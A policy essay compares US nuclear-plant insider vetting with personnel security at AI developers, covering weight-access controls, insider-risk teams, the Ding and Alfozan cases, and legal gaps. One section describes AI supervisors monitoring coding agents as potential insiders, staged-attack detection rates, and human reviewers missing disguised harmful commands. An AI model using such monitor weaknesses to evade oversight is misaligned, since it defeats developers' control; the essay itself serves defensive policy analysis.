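Bunn and Sagan cite a study of computer sabotage in critical infrastructure in which 97% of the insiders had worried a supervisor or co-worker beforehand. In 92% of cases, the attack followed a setback at work such as a dismissal, demotion or dispute. Like the findings about known spies, these figures can't show how many workers who worry colleagues or suffer setbacks are harmless, but they suggest when a plant should pay attention. A licensee could review a person's access whenever it disciplines or demotes them, which would be better timed than a check every three or five years.

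Insiders can also study the defenses. Robert Hanssen, an FBI analyst who spied for Russia, searched the bureau's database for his own name to see whether anyone was investigating him. He also avoided jobs that required a lie detector test. Network administrators and access program staff at a plant have similar opportunities, which is a strong reason to check them most closely.

Schouten reports a Defense Department study in which 74% of the Americans who began spying in the 1980s did it for money alone, compared with only 7% of those who began between 1990 and 2007. In the later group, 57% acted out of divided loyalties and 22% because they were disgruntled. Credit checks would have been less useful against the later spies, so the study gives some support to the NRC's proposal to end credit rechecks. But saboteurs may have different motives from spies, and the motives could change again.

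Even much stricter vetting has failed. Schouten describes research on a US submarine base that housed nuclear weapons, where roughly 1,000 service members had passed a special reliability program. In one year, four of them committed serious violence, including two murders and a murder-suicide. But Schouten thinks a government insider threat program likely led to the intervention that stopped Christopher Hasson, a Coast Guard lieutenant, from carrying out a planned mass attack.

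Cases like Hasson's are easy to overlook. Bunn and Sagan deliberately collected failures, which helps explain how vetting fails but not how often it works. Their conclusion still holds because it is modest. They want organizations to keep screening and observing people, but never to assume this will catch everyone.

They also favor scrapping burdensome security rules that achieve little, because workers who think a rule is senseless tend to ignore it and may stop taking the others seriously. The NRC could cite this to defend its 2026 proposals, but it would need evidence that the checks it wants to drop achieve little.

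### Measures that do not depend on trust

Some insiders will pass every check, so a separate rule, 10 CFR 73.55(b)(9), requires each plant to have an insider mitigation program that limits the harm an insider could do. The program combines parts of the access authorization, fitness-for-duty, cybersecurity and physical protection programs. It is meant to make it as hard as possible for an insider to stop the plant from protecting its reactor core and spent fuel.

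The NRC considers several kinds of insider. A passive insider only supplies information. An active one helps attackers directly, for instance by opening a door or creating a diversion, and a violent one attacks equipment or people. Searches and patrols do little against a passive insider, who may only need to remember information and pass it on.

The main physical measures are:

- **Vital-area lists:** At least every 31 days, a manager who directs a person's work must confirm that the person still needs to enter each vital area. A chance of needing to enter one day is not enough, although people with emergency duties can stay on the list.
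- **Searches:** Guards search people for weapons, explosives and incendiary devices before they enter.
- **Patrols:** Armed officers patrol the areas that contain the most important equipment at random times. Licensees may use surveillance and tamper detection instead if these alert the guards quickly enough.
- **Checks for tampering:** Operators and guards learn to recognize signs of tampering. On every shift, operators look for problems that instruments in the control room would not show.
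- **Computer controls:** Restrictions on the plant's digital systems apply to the people who run them, too.

Vital-area lists would have helped most in a case like Doel's. They reduce both the number of people who could do the damage and the number of suspects afterward. A worker who can expect to remain anonymous among several hundred people may be deterred if he knows that only 15 could have entered the room. The 2026 proposal to let some licensees renew the lists every six months would weaken this effect, because people who had finished their work in an area could stay on its list for months.

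Requiring two people for sensitive tasks is a stricter way to limit what one person can do. Branch and Baker list two-person rules and peer checking among the typical measures for controlling access to work areas. The NRC guide relies on patrols, shift checks and the difficulty of damaging the core, which would usually require a saboteur to defeat a combination of equipment or operator actions. It doesn't recommend a general two-person rule. This approach is cheaper than doubling the staff on every sensitive job, but it gives a plant less protection against expensive damage that would not endanger the public.

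Two-person rules can fail if both people are coerced or conspire. The bank in Northern Ireland required two managers to open its vault, and the robbers coerced both. About 10% of the insider crimes in one database were conspiracies, yet Bunn and Sagan cite a survey of nuclear security experts in which nobody rated a group of insiders as a highly credible threat. Plants would be wise to test their defenses against at least two people working together.

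Vetting and physical measures have different gaps, as a comparison of several kinds of insider suggests:

| Insider | Most useful part of the program | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Planted by a hostile group | Background investigation and watchlist | The group picks someone with a clean record |
| Adopts a violent cause after hiring | Co-workers' reports | Colleagues notice nothing or stay silent |
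| Angry at the employer | Supervisors, complaint processes and tamper checks | Anger is too common to single anyone out |
| Sells help to pay debts | Credit and criminal rechecks | The debts arise between checks |
| Coerced through threats to family | Searches, patrols and limits on entry | The worker needs no forbidden item and has a reason to be there |

Physical measures can't fully replace judgment about people. The NRC warns that a licensee that lets someone with questionable behavior keep access is relying entirely on searches, patrols and barriers to stop an insider. But not every sign of trouble should count against a worker. The guide recommends that access staff work closely with the plant's confidential counseling program, so that they hear about people who may harm themselves or others, and that they avoid giving the impression that seeking help leads to punishment. Both aims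 are sensible, but a worker who hears that counselors sometimes talk to the access office may decide not to seek help.

### What a quiet record can prove

The small number of known attacks does not show whether the program works, because it could have several causes. Would-be attackers may have stayed away because they expected to be caught, or licensees may have rejected them for unrelated reasons without learning what they intended. Or perhaps hardly anyone wants to sabotage a nuclear plant.

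A record of no serious insider attacks in the roughly 16 years since the 2009 rule took full effect would be only modest evidence that the program prevented half of all such attacks. If attacks occur at random and, without the program, would happen somewhere in the US industry once every 16 years on average, the chance of seeing none in 16 years is e^(−1), or 37%. If the program cuts that rate in half, the chance rises to e^(−0.5), or 61%.

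Because of the same uncertainty, a decade without incident after the NRC relaxes its rules wouldn't show that the old rules were unnecessary. The count of attacks is also unreliable, because an incident like the one at San Onofre may never get a clear explanation.

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of sabotage at similar plants with and without the program, and a regulator could hardly leave some reactors unprotected for an experiment. Branch and Baker's study of whether to vet construction workers relied on published research and expert opinion, and weighing the costs and benefits of different requirements was outside its scope. The experts may well have been right, but their agreement can't show how many attacks a measure prevents.

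Realistic tests are difficult too. Bunn and Sagan note that a surprise test could endanger the plant or the testers, while staff who know about a test won't behave normally. They recommend that plants analyze security incidents and share the lessons, as the nuclear industry has long done with safety incidents.

Less serious incidents would give researchers more data. Bunn and Sagan mention an NRC study that identified 32 "possibly deliberate damaging acts" at 24 reactors and construction sites from 1974 to 1980, before the first access authorization rule. That is four or five a year, and most were attributed to insiders. Licensees must report suspected tampering to the NRC within an hour of discovery, so the agency should be able to publish a similar count for recent years without naming the plants. A large fall since the 1970s would be encouraging, although far fewer construction sites and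 better cameras and locks could explain some of it.

The NRC could also learn from the 2026 changes by introducing some of them at half the plants first, chosen at random, and comparing the two groups after two or three years. It could count the undisclosed arrests, impaired workers and signs of tampering each group discovered, and check how long the problems had lasted. Nearly all the results would concern ordinary unreliability, because even a trial covering every US plant would probably end before there were enough attacks to compare the groups.

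## How AI developers vet and monitor their staff today

An insider at an AI company may only need to copy a file to cause a disaster, while someone at a nuclear plant would have to damage equipment inside it. The most valuable files contain the model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model. Whoever copies them can run the model without the safeguards its developer puts around it.

Companies also want to protect the computer systems that train and run models, and their training methods, which a competitor could use to build a similar model. An insider who tampered with training could change how a model behaves for everyone who uses it.

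Model weights and training methods need different defenses. A large model's weights can take up several terabytes, so a company can slow a thief by capping how fast data leaves its network. At a hypothetical cap of 10 megabits per second, copying two terabytes would take about 18 days. Copying a five-megabyte document explaining how the company trained the model would take four seconds, and a researcher could simply remember the main ideas.

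### Who can reach what

Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that anyone with access to the company's code could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work (AsiaOne, *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say*, 2026). The company kept most of its code in a single repository. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now search that much material.

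OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, and that its main repository doesn't contain model weights. In August 2026, an executive reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure, according to one of AsiaOne's sources.

The complaints began before ChatGPT launched in 2022, and some staff concluded that management cared more about keeping up with competitors. Will DePue, a researcher who left in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". Nuclear licensees face similar pressure during a refueling shutdown, but only for a few weeks.

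Some people who could access a model don't work for its developer. The post *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security* argues that staff at the cloud companies that host Anthropic's models are a gap in its security.

### Controls on access

Anthropic has published more detail than most AI developers. Its February 2026 risk report lists ten notable controls on model weights. An employee who wants access needs a second employee's approval and a company-managed device. Privileged cloud accounts require a new login every hour. Other controls limit how fast data can leave sensitive systems, block unapproved software, and search activity logs for suspicious patterns.

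The second employee's approval is the closest of these measures to a nuclear plant's two-person rule. Anthropic wrote in *Frontier Model Security*, an early statement of the idea, that nobody should have permanent access to critical systems. Anyone who needs access must give a co-worker a business reason, and the access lasts for a limited time.

This works only if the co-worker thinks about the request. Anthropic reports a related problem with employees who review commands that AI agents propose to run. The reviews appear weak against even simple attempts to disguise a harmful command, probably because nearly every command is harmless and people stop paying attention. Employees who approve one another's requests may well stop paying attention too.

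In October 2024, Anthropic also described plans for internal clearance levels, an insider threat program that would encourage staff to report risks, and fake model weights as bait for thieves. It planned to simulate attacks by insiders and to sweep its offices regularly for listening devices. The plans were not binding, but the company said many of the measures were already in place.

The main weakness is that the protections aren't meant to stop the people best placed to steal model weights. Anthropic's current standard for powerful models, ASL-3, excludes "sophisticated insiders" from the threats it covers. Anthropic defines them as insiders who have lasting access to systems that process model weights, or can request temporary access. An employee doesn't need unusual skill to meet this definition. The two-person approval still applies to these insiders.

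Anthropic widened this exclusion in May 2025. Until then, it had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The company acknowledges that stopping such people would require it to invest more in security than it has so far.

OpenAI has described similar controls. Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* reports that several people must approve access to unreleased weights, and that the company limits outgoing network traffic and uses undisclosed detection methods. Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* reports that only employees cleared for the o1 project could discuss the model while it was being developed. In a document for foreign governments, OpenAI promises "explicit and continuous oversight" of everyone with access to its systems and models.

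Other developers make broader commitments. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that 11 of 12 company policies include provisions on securing model weights. Under Meta's 2025 framework, for example, only a core research team would have access to a model that Meta judged high-risk.

### What companies disclose about vetting

Much less is public about how companies decide whom to trust. OpenAI has told applicants in job advertisements to expect a background check, but not how many years it covers or what would disqualify them. None of the ten controls in Anthropic's risk report concerns an employee's past. By contrast, public federal rules specify which checks a nuclear plant must make and how often it must repeat them.

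Companies have some reason to keep their checks secret, since a spy could use a list of them to prepare. But even an applicant who knows that the company will call former employers can't be sure they will say nothing damaging.

*年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that security officers recommend checking candidates' backgrounds, social ties and finances, and even using lie detectors. US law bars most private employers from using lie detectors to screen applicants. The article also says that security teams have no veto and that about 90% of companies ignore the risk that a hostile party could compromise an executive. At a nuclear plant, nobody, however senior, gets unescorted access without the reviewing official's approval.

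### Insider-risk teams and monitoring by AI

OpenAI and Anthropic are expanding the teams that look for insider threats. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports that Anthropic had hired 33 people for counterintelligence work in 2026 by mid-November, compared with 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. Huxiu reports that OpenAI hired 22 in 2026 and nine in 2025. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) describes recruitment from US intelligence agencies.

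According to OpenAI's advertisement for a senior investigator, the job involves looking for threats in system logs, access records and public information, interviewing the people involved, and checking suppliers. Applicants need eight years' experience and a US security clearance, and the base salary is $230,400 to $500,000. Huxiu reports that in early 2024 the company advertised a more junior post that required three years' experience.

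The growth has not been steady. Zafar reports in *OpenAI Fires Members Of Team Responsible For Preventing Software Theft* that OpenAI dismissed some members of its insider-risk team. It is also hard to judge results from hiring numbers, because neither company has to report how many cases its investigators open or how many they miss.

Anthropic aims by January 1, 2027 to have central records of all its critical AI development work and to use AI to search them for "concerning behavior by insiders (both human and AI)". AI models count as potential insiders because they now write code and run commands inside the company, often with little supervision.

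According to Anthropic, an AI supervisor checked at least 10% of its coding agents' edits and commands for more than 90% of employees. The supervisor flagged about 10,000 items a week. Other models filtered out common false alarms and summarized the rest, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts. In one test, the supervisor caught 91% of 187 staged attacks.

Those figures concern AI agents, and the supervisor may do worse at monitoring people. The company can test its monitoring by staging thousands of attacks by an AI model, but it has few real cases of disloyal employees to learn from. Baweja and colleagues described the same problem at nuclear facilities.

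### Linwei Ding at Google

The best-documented insider case at an AI company involves Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. He worked on software for the data centers that train large AI models, and his job gave him legitimate access to confidential details of their chips and systems.

Google's security was more elaborate than that of most companies. According to the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), Google logged file transfers, limited sensitive information to staff who needed it for their work, and restricted network access for employees traveling to China. It also compared badge records with login locations to trigger an alert if an employee seemed to be in two places at once.

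Ding copied material into the Apple Notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded those to a personal account. This helped him avoid immediate detection. The dates in the indictment show how slowly Google learned what was happening:

| Date | Event | When Google found out |
|---|---|---|
| May 2022 to May 2023 | Ding uploads more than 500 confidential files | About December 29, 2023 |
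| November 24, 2023 | Ding pitches his own AI company to investors in Beijing | About December 29, 2023 |
| December 2, 2023 | Ding uploads more files to another personal account | By December 8, 2023 |
| December 4, 6 and 8, 2023 | A colleague scans Ding's badge in California while he is in China | About December 29, 2023 |

Google could have discovered Ding's earlier uploads on December 8, when an investigator asked him about the latest one. Ding said he wanted evidence of his own work and signed a statement that he had deleted all the files. Google did not review the earlier uploads until three weeks later, after he had resigned and booked a one-way flight to Beijing.

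According to The Wire China, the breakthrough was a tip to Google's security staff about Ding's presentation in Beijing. The tip came 19 months after the first uploads. Without it, Ding might have left the country before anyone examined the logs.

Background checks in 2019 would probably have found nothing, because the first known job offer from a Chinese startup came in 2022. The colleague with the badge knew more, and told Google that Ding had asked for help making it look as though he was in the office, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Software Engineer Stole AI Secrets, Feds Say*. The colleague may have thought of the help as a favor to a friend who wanted a longer trip, but it defeated the system that compared badges with logins.

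A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria let the theft convictions stand but threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not shown that Ding intended or knew he would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

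On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, according to Miller (2026), *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. The maximum was 10 years for each count. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

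### The recording device at OpenAI

In October 2026, federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer whom prosecutors accuse of hiding a recorder in an executive conference room. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) describes the charge as using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations. No court has decided whether the allegations are true.

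According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* (2026), a blog's summary of the prosecutors' account, staff found the device on about September 30 behind a television, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port. OpenAI estimated that it had been there for two days. Prosecutors also say that cameras had recorded Alfozan near the room, which he had no permission to enter, and that security staff later found a similar recorder in a bag with his wallet and ID.

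Prosecutors have since alleged that Alfozan was in regular contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who wanted to recruit him for an AI venture, and that he used an internal AI tool to find out which executives would meet Saudi ministers, AsiaOne reports. They also accuse him of uploading files to Dropbox and photographing confidential documents, according to *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (Moon, 2026).

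OpenAI's spokesperson presented the company's recent actions as proof that its security program works. Finding a recorder within two days is impressive, but the alleged searches and uploads are less reassuring because they would have left records that OpenAI could have examined earlier. Still, the searches alone would have been weak grounds for suspicion, since many employees look up meeting rooms and executives' travel for ordinary reasons.

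Neither Ding nor Alfozan is accused of taking model weights. That may mean the extra controls on weights work, but there are too few public cases to be confident, and a company might never discover a successful theft.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is the main US state law on advanced AI. It requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). The framework must cover how the developer protects unreleased model weights from people inside and outside the company. The law doesn't require background checks or set a standard of trustworthiness, so a developer could comply by accurately describing a weak vetting program and carrying it out.

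According to Anthropic's summary when it endorsed the bill, SB 53 protects employees who report violations or serious dangers to the public, and requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. A developer that breaks its published commitments can be fined.

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is more specific. Its Safety and Security chapter commits signatories to background checks on employees and contractors who could read or change unreleased weights, or who manage access to them. It also covers training on insider threats. This is the closest existing equivalent to the nuclear requirement, but the code doesn't list which records to check, set a schedule for repeating the checks or provide an appeal for people who fail. Signing is voluntary, and a company may show in other ways that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic,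 OpenAI and Google signed, but Meta refused.

OpenAI's current framework responds to both SB 53 and the European code, according to CIO Dive.

The White House unveiled an executive order on "super intelligence" and an accord with the industry in September 2026, according to a headline accompanying *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026). The criminal law that prosecutors used against Ding punishes theft but leaves employers to decide how to prevent it.

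### Proposals for stricter vetting

Much of the debate's vocabulary comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report from the research organization RAND. It defines five levels of security by the attackers each should stop. Level 3 is meant to stop cybercrime groups and insiders, and level 5 the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. Among other measures, the report recommends that developers give fewer people access to weights and set up insider threat programs.

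Google DeepMind adopted RAND's levels as recommended targets in its 2025 safety framework. Progress toward them has been slow. Security assessments put both OpenAI and Anthropic below level 3, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026). Anthropic's result is consistent with its decision to exclude sophisticated insiders from ASL-3.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called for extreme vetting, security clearances and constant monitoring of people working on the most advanced systems in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He argued that companies could not achieve the necessary security without the government. Requiring clearances would bring in investigators with far better information about foreign agents, but it could also exclude many of the foreign researchers on whom the leading companies depend.

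Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes that governments require large developers to run security programs that can withstand insider threats. Developers would publish a general description of their programs, give a government agency the details on request, and regularly test their defenses against insiders. They would have to tell the agency what kinds of weaknesses they found and whether they had fixed them.

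Under that plan, the company would run the program and the government would oversee it, the same division of work the NRC uses. But the plan's security provisions don't specify who should be vetted, what the checks should cover or what standard a person must meet. Two companies could give the government equally thorough documents even if one investigated every engineer's employment history and the other only searched for criminal convictions.

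Anthropic's framework doesn't cite the nuclear access rules as a model for these provisions. Anthropic came closer in the May 2026 version of its safety roadmap, where it suggested that the right comparison for the most capable AI "may be closer to nuclear energy or financial regulation" than to current software rules. The remark concerned government oversight in general and did not mention vetting staff.

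## How well each part of the nuclear model would fit AI developers

The nuclear access rule covers remote electronic access as well as physical entry, which makes it more suitable for AI companies. The eCFR text puts network administrators in the critical group, and an AI engineer who can copy model weights from home is a similar kind of insider.

The ratings in this table are editorial judgments, not research findings:

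| Part | Problem it would address at an AI company | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Background investigation | False histories, hidden dismissals, undisclosed foreign ties | Good, with more work on time spent abroad |
| Psychological assessment | Serious impairment among people with sensitive access | Poor |
| Drug and alcohol testing | Impairment, and habits that invite blackmail | Poor |
| Behavioral observation | Theft or tampering that colleagues could notice | Good, if limited to specific conduct |
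| Shared denials | A person removed by one company joins a rival | Useful but legally risky |
| Company audits | Managers who ignore their own rules | Very good |
| Government inspection | Companies that cut corners to keep up with rivals | Good, but needs a new law |

### Legal and institutional gaps

A nuclear company has to vet its workers to keep its license to run a reactor. US law requires no comparable license to train or sell an AI model, so no regulator can make good vetting a condition of staying in business.

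The nearest substitute is export control. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it would need a license to release its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to any foreign person, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026). Anthropic could not screen users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and cut off its own foreign employees. The department lifted the controls on June 30. The government can thus stop a model quickly, but this is a crude way to improve vetting. The NRC, by contrast, can make a plant correct a late criminal records check without shutting down the reactor.

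No agency inspects AI companies the way the NRC inspects nuclear plants. The closest candidate is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office within the Commerce Department that tests advanced models under voluntary agreements. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Edwards 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts its funding for the year at about $15 million and notes that neither companies nor other agencies are legally required to heed it. CAISI has some of the government's best technical staff, but they study models. Inspecting a vetting program would take different skills, such as reading personnel files and checking whether investigators called an applicant's references.

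AI companies also have no equivalent of the 1986 law that gives nuclear licensees access to FBI records. They can pay a screening firm to search court records, but California generally bars these firms from reporting convictions more than seven years old. A nuclear reviewing official, by contrast, must consider an applicant's entire criminal record.

The AI workforce also differs from the nuclear one. Researchers move often among a few competing companies, and many come from abroad. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated.

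Network access gives AI companies one advantage, because they can let researchers run experiments on a model through software that prevents them from copying the weights. Such software could replace a lot of vetting.

### Background investigation

A background investigation could show an AI company that an applicant had invented a job, taken files before leaving one, or kept a role at a competitor. The nuclear rule's three-year look-back would often be too short, because many researchers have spent most of that time at a university, where the rule requires little more than proof that they enrolled and received grades. An AI company would also need to ask who funded the applicant's research and whether the applicant had other employers.

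Just Security recommends matching the depth of the check to the person's access. Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and a search of government restriction lists. People who use unreleased models or test them for dangerous abilities would also answer questions about regular travel, business ties and continuing contacts in certain countries. The few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would face the closest scrutiny, based on the guidelines the government uses for security clearances.

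Those questions come from export rules for military technology, which give more weight to a person's contacts and conduct than to nationality. That is fairer than excluding whole nationalities, and probably more effective, since a spy can have any nationality. But the answers are hard to verify, as foreign credit records are for nuclear licensees. At a company where half the critical staff grew up abroad, much of the file could be records of inquiries that went unanswered.

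California law is another obstacle. An employer that hires an outside firm to investigate someone's character must describe the inquiry, get written permission and let the person request a copy of the report. Just Security quotes testimony by Tom Lyons, of the counterespionage organization 2430 Group, that a counterintelligence assessment "is not something that should be shared with the employment candidate". It proposes that the government keep the sensitive material and send the company only a recommendation, or that Congress override the state requirements for a few sensitive jobs.

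Applicants can't correct mistakes in records that are kept secret from them. An AI company could follow the nuclear rule for employment and court records, showing them to the applicant with sources' names removed, and keep only counterintelligence findings secret.

Credit checks face fewer legal obstacles. California bars most employers from using them but makes an exception for jobs with access to trade secrets. Debt is probably a weaker warning sign among highly paid researchers than among plant workers, though contractors who maintain the servers may have similar access and earn much less.

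The check would also need to continue after hiring. Nuclear workers must report their own arrests, but the warning sign in Linwei Ding's case was that he was founding a company in China while he worked at Google. AI companies should require people with sensitive access to disclose outside jobs, investments in competitors and approaches from foreign governments. A thief would lie, but a false declaration would give the company a clear reason to withdraw access, even if it could prove nothing else.

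The nuclear program was designed mainly to prevent sabotage, whereas AI companies worry most about theft by a foreign state. Operators may find the damage a saboteur does, but a spy wants everything to keep working, may wait years before acting, and can get a convincing false background from an intelligence agency. The government knows far more than any company about who works for such agencies. Even so, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*).

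### Psychological assessment and drug testing

Psychological tests are more useful for detecting impairment than for finding saboteurs, and impairment matters less at an AI company. A confused reactor operator could make a dangerous mistake within minutes. At an AI company, a colleague usually reviews an engineer's code before it takes effect, and the company can require two approvals for any irreversible action.

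The law is also less favorable. Unlike a nuclear licensee, an AI company has no federal rule to cite in defense of the test, so it would have to show a business necessity for testing current employees. That would be difficult because these tests predict misconduct only weakly. The company could test new hires after a job offer, but that would miss anyone whose problems began later.

Drug testing has similar problems. California's constitutional right to privacy applies to private employers, and courts there have accepted random tests much more readily for dangerous physical work than for office jobs. In *Luck v. Southern Pacific* (1990), a state appeals court upheld a jury award to a computer programmer fired by a railroad for refusing a random urine test. Since 2024, California has also barred most employers from penalizing workers for using cannabis away from work. A company could still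 test someone who seemed intoxicated while handling critical systems.

The fatigue rules may be more useful than the drug rules. AI companies are known for long hours before a launch, and a tired employee may approve an AI agent's harmful command or a colleague's improper request for access. Limiting the hours of people who give those approvals would cost little and not require the company to learn about their private lives.

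### Behavioral observation and staff who raise concerns

Observation by colleagues addresses a gap at AI companies. Training might have taught the colleague who scanned Ding's badge to refuse the request and report it.

AI developers could adapt observation to remote work by following the rule for low-risk nuclear plants, which requires people to watch for worrying conduct "in person or remotely by video", according to the eCFR. But a colleague on a video call sees very little of what an engineer does on a computer. Developers would have to rely mainly on access logs, and colleagues could report what the logs miss, such as a request to borrow a password. Only the logs would help with AI agents. *Personnel Security Needs a Makeover*, an article from the British defense research institute RUSI, counts these agents as a new kind of insider.

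The main objection is that behavioral observation could silence people who think their company is acting dangerously. Companies and the public need to hear from these people, but a manager could easily mistake them for disgruntled employees. Suppose a researcher argues on an internal forum that a model isn't safe to release, and two weeks later the researcher's manager reports "hostility toward the company". If the researcher loses access because of that report, others will learn to keep quiet.

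AI companies have already given staff reasons to be wary. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts how OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in equity in 2024 by refusing to promise never to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In January 2026, it dismissed a senior safety executive who had recently objected to a product launch. OpenAI said the dismissal was for sex discrimination against a male employee, which the executive denies, and was unrelated to the objections.

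Legal protection for AI workers is also weaker than for nuclear workers. The nuclear rule protects people who report possible violations of NRC requirements, and there are so many requirements that a serious safety concern will usually involve one. Far fewer rules apply to AI companies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that the US has no general whistleblower law for private companies, and that most states protect only reports of illegal conduct. A researcher who warned about a dangerous but legal experiment could have little protection.

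California's SB 53 fills part of this gap by protecting warnings about catastrophic risks, but Sayidali and colleagues note that the danger must involve more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A warning about a flaw that could injure 20 people would not qualify for protection unless the flaw also broke the law. Late amendments narrowed which workers qualify, according to Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025).

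Congress was considering broader protection in 2026. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody had broken a law. In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed an amendment to the annual defense bill with nearly identical protections that would also cover contractors. Neither measure had become law by late August.

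Companies could reduce the danger without waiting for Congress. They could limit mandatory reports to specific acts, such as copying restricted files, bypassing a control or using another person's login, and state that criticism of the company is never grounds for a report. Someone outside the company could review any decision to remove access from an employee who had raised a safety concern in the past year. With these limits, companies would miss some angry insiders who had not yet acted. That trade-off is reasonable because anger is a poor predictor of theft, and RUSI notes that organizations with high trust perform better on average.

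### Shared denials between competitors

Researchers change employers so often that a record shared among developers could be valuable. An engineer dismissed for copying training code could join a rival within weeks, and the old employer might confirm only the dates of employment. But if all the leading developers refused to hire someone because of that record, they could end that person's career in advanced AI.

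Nuclear licensees share access denials with each other because a federal rule requires it. AI companies would be doing so voluntarily, which would expose them to several kinds of lawsuit.

Antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to unreasonable limits on competition, including competition for workers. In *Anderson v. Shipowners Association* (1926), the Supreme Court allowed a sailor's antitrust suit against West Coast shipowners who had made sailors register with their association before any member could hire them. A joint blacklist of AI researchers would look similar and could draw the same kind of suit. In 2010, the Justice Department also sued Google, Apple and other technology companies for agreeing not to recruit one another's employees.

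AI companies would have a stronger legal position with a more limited exchange, in which they shared facts about serious security violations and each decided separately whom to hire. The analogy is to *Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States* (1925), in which the Supreme Court let manufacturers share facts about customers who might be defrauding them, partly because the companies had not agreed how to act on the information. Neither case involved security vetting, so the outcome would still be uncertain.

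Defamation law favors the same approach. Truth is a defense, and California gives some protection to employers who answer, without malice, a prospective employer's questions about a worker. A company can prove a statement such as "We withdrew access after the employee copied 40 restricted files." A database entry that reads "denied" is riskier, because readers may assume the person was a spy when the actual problem was an unexplained gap in employment.

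Employment law makes a central database even harder to set up. California makes it a crime to use misrepresentations to keep former employees from getting work. It allows truthful statements about why someone left, but only if another employer asks. A database run jointly by companies could also count as a credit-reporting agency under federal law, which would require it to ensure accuracy and investigate disputes.

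The best version for AI companies would therefore be a detailed reference on request. An applicant for a sensitive job would sign a release, and the former employer would report only established security violations. The applicant would see the report and could dispute it before the new company decided. This would be slower than the nuclear system, in which one plant must warn another the same day. If Congress wanted that speed, it could authorize urgent warnings, with penalties for companies that used them to punish critics or keep staff from leaving.

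### Company audits and government inspection

Audits would carry over almost unchanged. An independent team could check every two years whether the AI developer had vetted everyone with sensitive access, removed access from people who had changed jobs, and investigated reports fairly. The audit should also cover the cloud companies that host the AI model.

AI companies could test their controls more realistically than nuclear plants can, because a failed test would endanger nobody. An auditor could send employees requests that have no good business reason and count how many they approve, or try to copy a harmless file the size of the real model weights. The auditors would need close supervision, because a list of the weaknesses they found would help a thief.

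A company can ignore an audit that nobody outside it will read. At nuclear plants, the NRC can at least ask to see the results. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND report that studied seven US security systems, including the nuclear one, describes how Congress could create a similar regulator for AI. A new institute in the Commerce Department would approve companies' security plans, inspect them in person and try to break into their systems. Penalties could go as far as suspending a company's operations.

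Mitch and colleagues rate this as the most secure and most burdensome of their four options. The others are security conditions for selling AI to the government, an industry certification program, and voluntary cooperation. The conditions on government sales are the most promising substitute for a license, because the government could set them without a new law. But a company could avoid them by giving up federal customers.

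The Great American AI Act, a draft House bill, would require developers to hire auditors licensed by CAISI but would not require them to follow the auditors' recommendations, according to Transformer. The draft would also authorize $100 million for CAISI. Transformer gave the bill little chance of passing in the current Congress because it would override more state law than most Democrats would accept. In October 2026, the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee proposed a separate framework for catastrophic AI risks, according to Law360.

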